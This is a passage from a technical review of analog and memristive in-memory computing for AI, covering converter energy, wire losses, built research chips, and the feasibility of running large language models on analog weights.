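Another method adds the same offset to every weight to make them all positive, then subtracts the offset's contribution from each column's current. This needs about half as many devices. However, Karfakis and Gupta point out that noise in the reference column, or drift that the assumed offset does not match, adds the same error to every output.

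Precision is the other difficulty, since many devices cannot reliably hold 256 levels. Bit slicing splits a large number into smaller ones. To multiply 183 by 90 with 4-bit parts, write 183 as 11 × 16 + 7 and 90 as 5 × 16 + 10. The four partial products are 11 × 5 = 55, 11 × 10 = 110, 7 × 5 = 35 and 7 × 10 = 70, and

55 × 256 + (110 + 35) × 16 + 70 = 16,470

Digital hardware multiplies by 16 or 256 by shifting the bits, which takes very little computation. The weight slices usually sit in different columns, while the input slices enter the array one after another. If the circuit sends inputs one bit at a time, a DAC only has to switch between two voltages.

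Slicing requires more conversions, four instead of one in this example, and any error in the top partial product is multiplied by 256 along with the product itself. Mannocci and colleagues calculate that, for 16-bit numbers, 1-bit slices amplify noise hundreds of times more than 8-bit slices do. But wider slices need devices with more levels and ADCs with more bits.

### What the converters cost

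Most designs use a successive-approximation ADC. It compares the signal with the middle of its range, then with the middle of the half that contains the signal, and so on, and each comparison yields one bit. Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst (2024), in *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?*, model the energy of one conversion as

energy = (*k*1 × *b* + *k*2 × 4^*b*) × *V*²

where *b* is the number of bits and *V* the supply voltage. The first term covers the comparisons. The second comes from thermal noise. Each extra bit halves the gap between levels, so the noise voltage has to halve too. Noise on a capacitor falls only with the square root of its capacitance, so the capacitor must be four times as large and takes four times the energy to charge.

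With the constants that Sun and colleagues give for a 28-nanometre process at 0.9 volts, the formula yields:

| ADC bits | Energy per conversion | Per MAC, 64 rows | Per MAC, 512 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 pJ | 5.1 fJ | 0.6 fJ |
| 6 | 0.49 pJ | 7.6 fJ | 1.0 fJ |
| 8 | 0.70 pJ | 11 fJ | 1.4 fJ |
| 10 | 1.7 pJ | 26 fJ | 3.2 fJ |
| 12 | 14.6 pJ | 230 fJ | 28 fJ |

A femtojoule (fJ) is a thousandth of a picojoule. One conversion serves every device in the column, so taller arrays use less conversion energy per device. Going from 8 to 12 bits multiplies the conversion energy by 21. The same change would multiply a digital multiplier's energy by about 2.25, because that energy grows roughly as the square of the number of bits. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analog computing is largely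 restricted to precisions of up to 8 bits.

The other components use little energy by comparison. An 8-bit DAC uses about 0.3 picojoules by the same model, or 0.6 femtojoules per MAC when 512 columns share it. A 10 µS device with 0.1 volts across it for 10 nanoseconds dissipates 1 femtojoule. At 50 µS and 0.2 volts, it would dissipate 20 femtojoules, so low conductance also matters. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* analyzes ISAAC, an early memristive accelerator design, and finds that peripheral circuits use roughly half of a tile's energy, with ADCs the largest single item.

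These figures are also favourable because Sun and colleagues fitted their formula to the most efficient ADCs. Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* that published converters with the same resolution and speed can differ in energy by orders of magnitude.

Sun and colleagues calculate the number of bits a column's ADC needs as the number of input bits plus half the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows, *n*. For 512 rows, that is 8.5 bits with 4-bit inputs and 12.5 with 8-bit inputs. The row count matters because the ADC's range must cover the case where every product has its maximum value. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so a typical sum spans only about 1/√*n* of that range, or a twenty-third for 512 rows, and most of the ADC's levels go unused.

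Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, measured how the precision of analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) affects the accuracy of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They simulated a design that splits 8-bit numbers into 4-bit slices and can run each ADC at 9 or 12 bits. With 80% of the computation at 12 bits, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 65.8%, compared with 66.6% for 8-bit digital arithmetic. With only about a sixth at 12 bits, it fell to 59.9%. According to the table, four 12-bit conversions use 114 femtojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). Nvidia's Rubin uses about 260 femtojoules per MAC for the whole chip, although it is made with a much newer process.

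Far fewer bits can be enough if the ADC's range fits the signal. Karfakis and Gupta fitted each array's ADC range to its typical outputs and spread out extreme values with a mathematical rotation that digital logic later undoes. In their simulations of RRAM with 6-bit ADCs, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 came within 2.2 percentage points of its original accuracy. Chen and colleagues assumed a fixed range, arguing that rescaling an analog signal before conversion adds a lot of noise. Whether 6 bits or 12 are needed therefore depends mostly on how well a real circuit can match the range to the signal.

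ADCs also take up space. In the model of Sun and colleagues, each extra bit of resolution multiplies an ADC's area by about 1.8, and an 8-bit ADC covers around 2,100 square micrometres. One ADC for each of 512 columns would fill about a square millimetre, while the array would fill only 0.07 square millimetres if its memory cells were half a micrometre across. Several columns therefore usually take turns using one ADC, so the crossbar's "single step" takes several steps in practice.

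### Wires and leakage limit the size of an array

Tall arrays make better use of each conversion, but they lose more voltage in their wires. The crossbar formula assumes that every device receives the full input voltage, but real wires have resistance, so some of the voltage drops along them (IR drop). Suppose there is 1 ohm of wire between neighbouring devices, and every device in a column has a conductance of 50 µS and an input of 0.2 volts. Each device adds 10 µA, so the current builds up along the column. With 64 rows, the total drop is 21 millivolts, about a tenth of the input. The drop grows with the square of the number of rows, so with 512 rows the same calculation gives 1.3 volts, more than six times the input, and the actual currents would be far below the correct ones.

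Lower conductances reduce the fraction of the input that is lost, but a higher input voltage does not, because the drop rises in proportion. An array of 512 rows would lose about a tenth of its input if the devices averaged 0.8 µS. The conductances used to reach the record of 2,048 levels in one device are far too high for an array of this size. At the top level, 4,100 µS, a column of only eight devices would lose about 15% of its input.

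More detailed simulations give similar limits. In *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026), the signal-to-noise ratio fell by more than 20 decibels as tiles grew from 64 to 1,024 rows, so errors grew more than tenfold relative to the signal. RRAM needed 64-row tiles to stay above 20 decibels, the level at which the error is a tenth of the signal. Two-terminal ferroelectric devices stayed above that level with tiles of up to 256 rows.

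Designers can recover some of the loss. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) lists three methods: connecting the array to its inputs and outputs at more points, correcting the results digitally, and programming different conductances. The last method works because a crossbar with resistive wires still multiplies by a matrix, though not the one programmed into it. If the wire resistances are known, a computer can calculate which conductances will produce the intended matrix.

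Current can also leak through cells other than the one being read. Suppose a circuit reads a 1-megohm cell, and the three cells that form a rectangle with it are each 10 kilohms. Current can flow along the row to the first of these cells, through it to another column, through the second to another row, and through the third back to the column being read. This sneak path has a resistance of only 30 kilohms, so the cell appears to be about 29 kilohms instead of 1 megohm. *Current Should Not Sneak* (2026) proposes codes that avoid storing such patterns, but they suit digital data better than weights, whose values the network determines.

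Sneak paths matter when the circuit writes or checks a single cell, but they matter little during a multiplication, because the circuit then fixes the voltage of every row and column. The common solution is to put a transistor in series with each device and switch on only the transistors of the devices in use. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this adds area, since each device needs a transistor and a signed weight needs two of each. The transistor also sets a minimum size for the cell, however small the memristive device becomes.

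### Layers that do not fill the array

A column performs 512 MACs per conversion only if each output depends on 512 inputs. In a depthwise convolution, which is common in small image-recognition models, each output may depend on just nine. A column then performs nine MACs per conversion, and an 8-bit ADC uses 78 femtojoules per MAC instead of 1.4.

Andrulis and colleagues compared four versions of an accelerator that add up to 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 values before converting the sum, with ADCs of 6 to 9 bits. On a large layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, longer sums saved energy. A small layer had too few values to make use of the longer sums, so the high-resolution ADCs only increased energy use. The two middle versions used the least energy over the whole network.

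Language models fit the arrays better because their matrices have thousands of rows, but the last array isn't always full. One layer of LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 inputs, which fill 21.5 arrays of 512 rows. Chen and colleagues fill the empty half of the last array with a second copy of the weights in the other half, which doubles the signal, and then divide the result by two.

Digital circuits still compute the model's activation functions, which are the nonlinear steps between matrix multiplications, and the normalization steps that keep vectors to a standard size. They usually compute attention's matrix products too, because both matrices are new for each input, and writing them into memristive devices would take too long and wear the devices out.

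This remainder accounts for few of the operations but much of the energy. In Chen and colleagues' model of one LLaMA-2-7B block, the arrays perform 829 billion operations at 15.7 to 25.1 TOPS/W, depending on the ADCs, while the digital circuits perform 69 billion at 1.24 TOPS/W. The digital circuits therefore perform 8% of the operations but use between half and two-thirds of the energy. Even if the arrays used no energy, total consumption would fall by only a third to a half.

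### From a macro's efficiency to a system's

Designers often measure the energy efficiency of just the array and its converters, together called a macro. They leave out the memory that feeds the macro, the links between macros and all the digital work, and they assume that the array is always full. *In-Memory ADC-Based Nonlinear Activation Quantization for Efficient In-Memory Computing* (2026) reports 246 TOPS/W for a macro and 31.5 TOPS/W for a simulated system of the same design running ResNet-18.

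Normalizing for precision can inflate the efficiency figure further. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports a "normalized" 3,558 TOPS/W, which is an efficiency of about 111 TOPS/W multiplied by the number of bits in the input (4), the weight (2) and the output (4).

One macro, analysed at several levels, shows the size of both effects. Lee and colleagues built it in 2024 from SRAM, the ordinary fast memory on processors, rather than from memristive devices. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) converts the macro's 1-bit rating to 8 bits by dividing by 64, because an 8-bit multiplication contains 8 × 8 one-bit products. Chen and colleagues based their system model on the same macro and estimated the ADCs separately.

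| What the figure covers | TOPS/W | Advantage over digital | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, 1-bit | 8,161 | not comparable | *IMC-CLINIC* |
| Macro, 8-bit equivalent | 127.5 | 25 times | *IMC-CLINIC* |
| Modelled system, matrix layers only | 16.9 | 7 times | Chen and colleagues |
| Modelled system, whole block | 8.6 | 3.8 times | calculated from Chen and colleagues |

The last two rows use the setting that nearly matched digital accuracy. Their digital baseline has the same 28-nanometre process and memory traffic as the analog design, which isolates the effect of the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues say this baseline does not represent an optimized commercial chip. Rubin's 7.6 TOPS/W in 8-bit arithmetic is a peak figure from a newer process, while 8.6 is an estimate for an actual workload, so the two are not equivalent. Comparing Rubin with the 8,161 in the top row would wrongly suggest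 a thousandfold gain.

A fair comparison uses the same precision, manufacturing process, task and accuracy, and counts the same parts of each system. It should also state how many of the numbers were zero, because zeros save energy in many circuits. Sun and colleagues found that the published reports on several chips omit this figure.

### Computing in ordinary memory

Lee's macro shows that in-memory computing does not require a new material. Rojkov and colleagues report that practical designs have largely converged on SRAM. The two main types are digital and analog. In the digital type, a logic gate beside each memory cell multiplies one bit of the input by one bit of the weight, and a tree of adders sums the products exactly. In the analog type, each cell puts charge on a small metal capacitor, and the column combines the charges. Manufacturers can make these capacitors very precisely,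 which removes most of the analog noise, but the design still needs an ADC.

Sun and colleagues found that digital arrays used less energy than analog arrays at sizes up to 64 × 64, while analog arrays did better at larger sizes. On four small benchmark networks, the two types had similar energy efficiency at the system level, but digital arrays computed more per unit of area.

SRAM does not drift, can be rewritten practically without limit and is available in the newest manufacturing processes, but its capacity is limited. A standard cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so an 8-bit weight takes 48, while a memristive version with two 4-bit slices and paired devices takes four transistors and four devices. A large model does not fit in the SRAM, so the chip has to keep loading weights from outside, as today's accelerators do. SRAM also loses its contents without power.

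According to Chen and colleagues, reading high-bandwidth memory takes about 4 picojoules per bit, or 32 per 8-bit weight. Their efficiency figures are for prefill with 2,048 tokens, which spreads the 32 picojoules over 2,048 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). When a model generates text for a single user, it uses each loaded weight for only one MAC. Loading the weight then takes about 270 times as much energy as the MAC, so computing in SRAM saves almost no energy. Arrays of memristors or flash cells could hold the whole model and avoid this loading, which is a stronger argument for them than the efficiency of their arithmetic.

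### Circuits that settle to a solution

A crossbar can also run in reverse, receiving currents and finding the voltages that would produce them, which amounts to solving a matrix equation. An operational amplifier connects to each output wire and drives one of the input wires. If the current arriving at the output wire does not balance the current injected there, the amplifier adjusts the voltage on the input wire it drives until the two balance.

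In the earlier example, the circuit would receive 12 and 6 µA and settle at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, apart from a change of sign. With the misprogrammed devices, it would settle at 0.195 and 0.102 volts. The circuit reaches these voltages without a processor carrying out a sequence of steps. Mannocci and colleagues contrast this with digital methods, whose work typically grows with the cube of the matrix size.

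Solving equations with this circuit has stricter requirements than multiplying. For some matrices the feedback is unstable, and the voltages grow until the amplifiers reach their limits. The amplifiers' finite gain and speed also affect how accurate the answer is and how long it takes. Most importantly, solving an equation can magnify errors, and the matrix's condition number measures the worst-case magnification. It is about 2 in the example, but if it were 100, a 1% error in the conductances could make the answer completely wrong.

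*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. Large matrices can be divided into blocks that fit the available arrays. To improve precision, a digital processor calculates how far the analog solution is from satisfying the equations, the circuit solves for a correction, and these steps repeat. If each analog solution is accurate to 10%, six rounds reduce the error to about one in a million. ADCs of 4 to 8 bits are therefore sufficient.

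Running a neural network doesn't require solving matrix equations of this kind, so settling circuits would not speed up a trained language model. They might instead help with training, where some methods solve such an equation to choose better weight updates.

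## Memristive chips built so far and what they measured

Several groups have built memristive chips and run neural networks on them, though many of the system-level figures for analog computing come from simulations. The chips classify images and recognize speech nearly as accurately as low-precision software, but they are small. IBM's largest has about 35 million devices, and the network that SK hynix and TetraMem ran on their chip in 2026 had only about 36,000 weights. Developers have measured some of the speeds and efficiencies they quote, but others are targets or come from simulations of circuits that nobody has built.

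### The research chips of 2022 and 2023

In many early experiments, a memristive chip did part of the computation and the rest was simulated, so the reported accuracy depended partly on simulation. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy on hardware in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*. Their 130-nanometre chip, NeuRRAM, has 48 cores of 65,536 RRAM devices each, or 3.1 million devices in total. Each signed weight uses two devices, so the chip holds about 1.6 million weights.

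NeuRRAM correctly classified 99% of a set of handwritten digits, 85.7% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test, and 84.7% of a set of spoken commands. *A review of memristor* describes these results as comparable to software with 4-bit weights. The researchers reached this accuracy partly by adapting the networks to the chip. They added noise during training, then programmed some networks one layer at a time and retrained the later layers on the chip's measured outputs, so that these layers could make up for errors in the earlier ones. This works well for one chip in a laboratory, but a manufacturer would not want to retrain a network for every chip it sells.

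Reviews differ on how much energy NeuRRAM saves. *A review of memristor* reports that it is twice as energy-efficient as earlier RRAM chips, while *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that it uses 2.3 times less energy than its digital counterparts. The second claim looks like a misreading, because in the original paper 2.3 is the top of a range for the product of energy and delay, and the comparison is with other RRAM chips.

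IBM described two larger chips in 2023, both built with PCM devices on a 14-nanometre process. The one in *Nature Electronics* has 64 cores, each storing 65,536 weights with four devices per weight, or 16.8 million devices in total. It reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and generated captions for photographs. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* gives its speed as 63.1 TOPS and its efficiency as 9.76 TOPS/W. Those figures cover only matrix multiplication, in the less precise of two reading modes. In the more precise mode, which reads each array in four phases instead of one, IBM reported 16.1 TOPS and 2.48 TOPS/W.

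IBM's other chip, described in *Nature*, has about 35 million devices and recognizes speech. A small network that spots keywords ran entirely on the chip and was as accurate as it was in software. In a harder test, IBM spread a standard transcription network with 45 million weights over more than 140 million devices on five chips. IBM called the network's accuracy near-equivalent, although it got about 9.3% of words wrong, about a quarter more than the 7.5% in software.

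The speech chip's measured efficiency was up to 12.4 TOPS/W. IBM estimated 6.7 TOPS/W for a complete transcription system. The chips did the matrix multiplications and a conventional computer did the remaining steps, so the estimate had to assume digital circuits that were not on the chips.

Digital hardware has since closed much of this gap. When IBM published the 64-core chip's best figure, 9.76 TOPS/W, it was about 3.5 times the 2.8 TOPS/W that Nvidia's H100 achieves in 8-bit arithmetic. It is less than 1.3 times Rubin's 7.6 TOPS/W. Nvidia's ratings also cover a whole processor with its memory, so even that comparison favors the analog chip. A new PCM chip made on a newer process would presumably exceed 9.76 TOPS/W.

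### The SK hynix and TetraMem chip

SK hynix, one of the largest makers of memory chips, began a research partnership with TetraMem in 2024. TetraMem's chief executive, Glenn Ge, mentioned an existing investment tie between the two companies (StorageNewsletter, 2024). In July 2026 they and the University of Southern California presented a complete 65-nanometre system on a chip. It has a small digital processor that directs ten neural processing units, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*. Nine of the units each have a 256 × 256 crossbar with 256 DACs and 256 ADCs, all 8-bit.

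The tenth unit handles depthwise convolutions, the layers that leave most of an ordinary crossbar idle. For example, 28 filters of nine weights each would take up a block of 252 rows and 28 columns, because each filter needs its own nine rows and its own column. In a normal layout, the weights form a diagonal band that fills only 252 of the 7,056 cells, or 3.6%. The tenth unit's selection lines zigzag across the block, and each line switches on a different diagonal band, so 28 sets of filters can share the block and every cell can hold a weight. However, each column still adds up only nine products per conversion.

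The test network was a cut-down MobileNet, a type of image-recognition model for phones, and its task was Visual Wake Words, which asks whether a picture contains a person. It was right 80.36% of the time, the same as a software version with 4-bit weights. Each device could hold only slightly more than 2 bits, so the chip used a second group of devices to compensate for programming errors in the first, which brought the weights to roughly 4 bits. (TetraMem's record for a single device is 11 bits, but SK hynix developed and made the devices on this chip.)

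The network used the depthwise unit and five of the other nine units. At two devices per weight, its 36,000 weights would occupy about a ninth of the chip's 646,000 devices.

Each processing unit has a peak speed of 0.254 TOPS. The chip's figure of 2.54 TOPS is ten times that, but Tom's Hardware notes that the paper does not establish whether all ten units can run at once. The paper also gives no speed for the network as a whole. Even 2.54 TOPS would be about a sixteenth of what Microsoft requires of a Copilot+ laptop. A 256 × 256 crossbar performs 131,072 operations per matrix-vector multiplication, so at 0.254 TOPS each multiplication takes about half a microsecond. The currents settle much faster, so most of that time is presumably spent sending inputs and converting outputs.

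Efficiency was 21.3 TOPS/W at 100 megahertz and 11.9 at 400. The paper claims an advantage of about ten times over Nvidia's A100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is plausible because the A100's ratings come to 1.6 TOPS/W. But the A100 dates from 2020, and the advantage over Rubin is only 2.8 times in 8-bit arithmetic and 1.4 times in 4-bit. The chip combines 8-bit inputs with 4-bit weights, so its precision falls between the two. That is still a good result for a 65-nanometre process, many generations behind Rubin's. It does not show that the advantage would hold in a chip thousands of times faster, which would need far more wiring and memory to keep its crossbars in use.

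Another approach puts only some of the weights in memristive devices. *A mixed-precision memristor and SRAM compute-in-memory AI processor* describes a chip that divides a network among memristive arrays, SRAM arrays and small digital units, according to how sensitive each part is to errors. The chip reached 40.91 TFLOPS/W on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, with an accuracy loss below 0.45%. On MobileNet-v2, with a harder set of photographs, efficiency fell to 28.63 TFLOPS/W, perhaps partly because of MobileNet's depthwise layers.

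### TetraMem's commercial chips

TetraMem is also trying to sell its own memristive AI chips. It aimed to ship evaluation kits for its 22-nanometre chip, the MLX200, in the second half of 2026, but there was no public sign by early December that any had shipped. Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge*, an interview with Ge, describes a 22-nanometre chip for very small models, with 4 megabytes of RRAM, enough for about 4 million 8-bit weights. TetraMem lists similarly modest uses for the MLX200, such as voice processing, wearable devices and always-on sensors.

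The next chip, the MLX300, would be much larger. TetraMem announced its tape-out in October 2026, meaning that the company had sent the finished design to be manufactured. According to RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*, the chip uses a 12-nanometre process and can store 64 million 4-bit weights, and TetraMem is targeting 50 to 80 TOPS/W or more. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) adds that a digital vector processor sits beside the RRAM. The MLX300 cannot be measured until the first chips come back from manufacturing.

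TetraMem intends the chip for audio, vision and small language models. The chip can hold only about half the weights of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A model with 10^11 weights would need about 1,600 of these chips just for storage.

| Chip | Process and device | Size | Accuracy on the chip | Peak speed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM, 2022 | 130 nm RRAM | 3.1 million devices | 85.7% on CIFAR-10, similar to 4-bit software | no figure | twice that of earlier RRAM chips |
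| IBM 64-core, 2023 | 14 nm PCM | 16.8 million devices | 92.8% on CIFAR-10 | 63.1 TOPS | 9.76 TOPS/W, matrix multiplication only |
| IBM speech, 2023 | 14 nm PCM | 35 million devices | 9.3% of words wrong; software 7.5% | no figure | 12.4 TOPS/W measured; 6.7 estimated for a system |
| SK hynix and TetraMem, 2026 | 65 nm RRAM | 646,000 devices | 80.36% on Visual Wake Words, same as 4-bit software | 2.54 TOPS in theory | 21.3 TOPS/W at 100 MHz |
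| MLX200, 2026 | 22 nm RRAM | 4 MB | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| MLX300, taped out 2026 | 12 nm RRAM | 64 million 4-bit weights | not yet tested | not yet tested | target of 50–80 TOPS/W |

### Chips that solve equations

Some of the most striking speed claims come from chips that don't run trained networks. In *Nature Electronics* in October 2025, Zuo and colleagues at Peking University described an RRAM solver for matrix equations. It uses the refinement loop that Ulmann and colleagues describe, but also does the digital processor's part in RRAM, by splitting each number into slices. Each device holds 3 bits, so a 24-bit number takes eight devices.

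In experiments, the solver inverted 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, about as precise as 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. It also separated the signals in a simulated radio system with many antennas, matching a digital processor after only three rounds. These results are an advance in analog precision. The group also projects that the method could give 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors. However, a digital processor can invert a 16 × 16 matrix with a few thousand multiplications, so an experiment of this size does not test the projected speed advantage.

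A chip from the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University works on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. With four nodes linked in a square, the best division puts opposite corners together, so all four links run between the groups. With 96 nodes there are about 4 × 10^28 possible divisions, too many to check one by one.

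The chip gives each node an electrical state that can settle at one of two values, and stores the links between nodes as conductances in a crossbar. The crossbar's currents push each node away from its neighbours' values. The circuit might otherwise stop at a division that is not the best but that no single change could improve, so the group gradually alters the circuit's behaviour as it runs to help it escape. *An efficient synchronous updating memristor based Ising solver for combinatorial optimization* describes an earlier Hong Kong design with a 64 × 64 array, in which digital circuits updated the nodes after every analog step. The new chip keeps the whole loop analog, which avoids converting between analog and digital signals at each step.

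GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) describes a 180-nanometre chip, reported in *Science* on December 3, 2026, that solved Max-Cut problems. The chip has 96 nodes, any two of which can interact. The headline result, a solution in at most 1 microsecond using at most 69.9 nanojoules, comes from simulating a larger circuit with 800 nodes. That time excludes loading the problem and reading the answer.

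Digital chips are close to the same speed on some versions of the problem. *A 28nm 27,648-Spin Multichip Digital Ising Accelerator with Pegasus Connectivity* (2026) reports a time of 1.11 microseconds for a Max-Cut problem with about 27,000 nodes on four chips. This time is also a projection, to a clock speed of 140 megahertz, but it is a safer one because a digital circuit takes the same number of clock cycles at any speed at which it works. The behaviour of a larger analog circuit depends on wire resistance and noise, which a simulation may model inaccurately.

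The digital chips also solve an easier problem, since each of their nodes can connect to at most 15 others. A fully connected digital design in the same comparison needed up to a millisecond for 2,000 nodes. A crossbar therefore has the most to offer on densely connected problems, if the 800-node circuit works as simulated.

### A chip that uses drift

A 40-nanometre chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences makes use of PCM's drift, which is a nuisance in chips that store weights. The chip runs a neural dynamical system, which combines a neural network with a differential equation. The network computes how fast each point on a surface should move, and a solver moves the points in small steps. In a test, the surface gradually took on the folds of a patient's cerebral cortex recorded in a brain scan.

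Longer steps let the solver finish sooner but add error, so it tries a step, estimates the error and tries a shorter one if the error is too large. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) describes how the chip stores the step length as the conductance of a PCM cell and times the write pulses so that the conductance drifts by a predictable amount. This drift adjusts the step length, so no digital circuit has to repeatedly read and rewrite the number. Other cells in the array hold the network's weights at 16 levels, eight positive and eight negative, in matrices of at most 128 × 128.

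*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports a latency of 2.12 milliseconds. In *首款神经动力学芯片问世*, 晋 (2026) says that this is the time for one iteration and that the chip is 3.82 to 36.27 times faster than specialized accelerators for the same kind of calculation. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) makes the result sound broader than it is. The group set a target of 10 milliseconds because brain activity changes over tens of milliseconds, and the chip met it on one type of calculation.

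The most widely reported figure is the developers' claim that the chip reconstructs a brain surface 50 to 478 times faster than an A100, as Chik (2026) reported in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*. Maier notes that these results combine the chip's measured latency with a simulation of the rest of the system. The times Maier lists show that the speedup depends on the error tolerance. At the strictest tolerance, which is closest to what a surgeon who needs an accurate surface would use, the GPU takes 21 seconds and the chip 426 milliseconds, a ratio of about 50. At the loosest, the times are 1.8 seconds and 3.8 milliseconds, a ratio of nearly 480.

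The solver can use drift because it accepts any step that is short enough, as long as the length is known. Most neural networks have no such adjustable quantity, and their weights must keep the values they were set to.

### Memory sells, analog AI mostly does not

Chipmakers already mass-produce memristive devices as ordinary memory. In 2013, Panasonic put RRAM in a microcontroller, a small processor for appliances and sensors. Nordic Semiconductor's nRF54L15, a wireless chip made in a 22-nanometre process, has 1.5 megabytes of RRAM. Infineon chose RRAM from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC for a family of automotive controllers, and STMicroelectronics builds PCM into its own automotive controllers.

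The devices in these products can be much less precise than those in an analog AI chip. A memory cell only has to be clearly high or clearly low, and error-correcting codes can repair the occasional wrong bit. In an analog multiplication, the errors of hundreds of cells combine in a single current and cannot be traced back to individual cells.

Optane, the PCM that Intel sold in storage drives from 2017 and in memory modules from 2019, worked but failed commercially. It was slower than ordinary working memory and more expensive than flash storage, and too few customers needed something in between. Low sales kept production costs high. Micron, which had developed the technology with Intel, gave up on it in 2021 and sold the factory. Intel announced in July 2022 that it was ending the business and wrote off $559 million of inventory. An analog AI chip would also need large sales to bring its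 cost down, and it would need new software.

Mythic, the company that got furthest in selling analog AI chips, used flash. A flash cell is a transistor that traps charge, and the amount of charge sets its conductance, so it can act as an analog weight without any new material. Mythic's M1076 chip held up to 80 million weights, more than the MLX300 will hold, and Mythic rated it at 25 TOPS. The company ran out of money in November 2022. New investors revived it the next year, and in December 2025 it raised $125 million to try again.

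Other companies have moved away from memristive devices. Rain, a start-up that began with memristive networks, switched to digital in-memory computing and was looking for a buyer by 2025. EnCharge AI sells analog technology based on SRAM and metal capacitors. IBM built the largest PCM chips, but in 2025 it put a digital AI accelerator, Spyre, on the market.

The companies that remain are still at an early stage. TetraMem has worked with TSMC since 2019 and will have taken at least seven years to produce an evaluation kit. The Next Web's *This memory chip works at 700 degrees Celsius* reports that TetraMem has moved its AI chips to 300-millimetre wafers, the size that high-volume factories use, with support from SK hynix and the US government's CHIPS Act. This removes one obstacle, but a company can also use such wafers to make only a few test chips. Weebit Nano, which licenses RRAM to chipmakers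 as ordinary memory, showed a board for in-memory computing at a trade fair in November 2026. *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) says the board is intended for AI researchers.

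## Running language models on analog weights

Language models are harder to run on analog arrays than the image and speech networks that memristive chips have handled so far. A large model has thousands of times more weights than any of those chips can store. It generates text one token at a time, so noise that changes one token can cause errors in every later one. Its attention step multiplies by numbers the model has just computed, which suits memristive devices poorly because they are slow to write and wear out with repeated writing.

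### A cell for every weight

A digital chip can use the same multiplier for every weight in a model because it fetches each weight from memory when needed. In a crossbar, the device that stores a weight is also its multiplier, so using a different weight requires either another device or rewriting the existing one. Karfakis and Gupta note that SRAM designs favour rewriting, loading the model's blocks one after another into the same arrays. Memristive designs keep each block in its own array.

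Analog chips have little choice but to hold all of a model's weights at once. Suppose a chip has devices for 10^9 weights and the model has 10^11. The chip would have to rewrite every device 100 times to generate one token, which would take about 17 minutes at a thousand weights every ten microseconds. The rewriting would also wear out the devices. *MoE Expert Execution in Disaggregated LLM Serving with a High-Bandwidth ReRAM Near-Memory* (2026) cites a 12-nanometre RRAM with an endurance of 10,000 write cycles, which would last for 100 tokens. RRAM with an endurance of a million cycles would last for 10,000 tokens, the length of a long essay.

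An analog machine therefore has to hold all of a model's weights at once, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts that number near or above a trillion for the largest models.

### Stacked flash and the area of a trillion weights

The densest analog array so far uses flash memory. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a macro that IBM and Micron built by bonding a 14-nanometre logic die to a wafer of 3D NAND, the stacked flash used in storage drives. Flash stores charge, so engineers do not usually count it as memristive, but its cells can serve as analog weights in the same way.

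The macro has four tiles, each with 48 usable layers of 512 × 256 weights. That makes about 24 million weights on 5 square millimetres of circuitry, or 4.8 million per square millimetre. Each weight uses four cells. Two hold its value at one of 16 levels, and the other two stay at the lowest conductance. The measured error was between what 3-bit and 4-bit digital weights would give.

At this density, a trillion weights need about 208,000 square millimetres (or about 199,000 if a million is counted as 1,024 × 1,024, as the paper does). A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the model would cover roughly three wafers of logic bonded to three of memory. It would need about 34 wafers at the density of a 2022 flash chip in the paper's comparison, and about 210 at the density of IBM's PCM speech chip. Three wafers is still a lot of silicon for one copy of a model,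 but it's no longer an absurd amount. In digital form, a trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the high-bandwidth memory of two Rubin GPUs.

The flash cells take up only about 0.25 of the 5 square millimetres. The rest is ADCs, input drivers, SRAM and control circuits. If all of that could shrink to the size of the memory, a trillion weights would fit on about a seventh of a wafer. Narayanan and colleagues expect to save area by simplifying the controller and the converters, but they don't say how much.

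The density comes from 48 tiers sharing one set of converters, which reduces speed because only one tier of each tile can work at a time. One multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds, so a pass through all 48 tiers takes about 17 microseconds.

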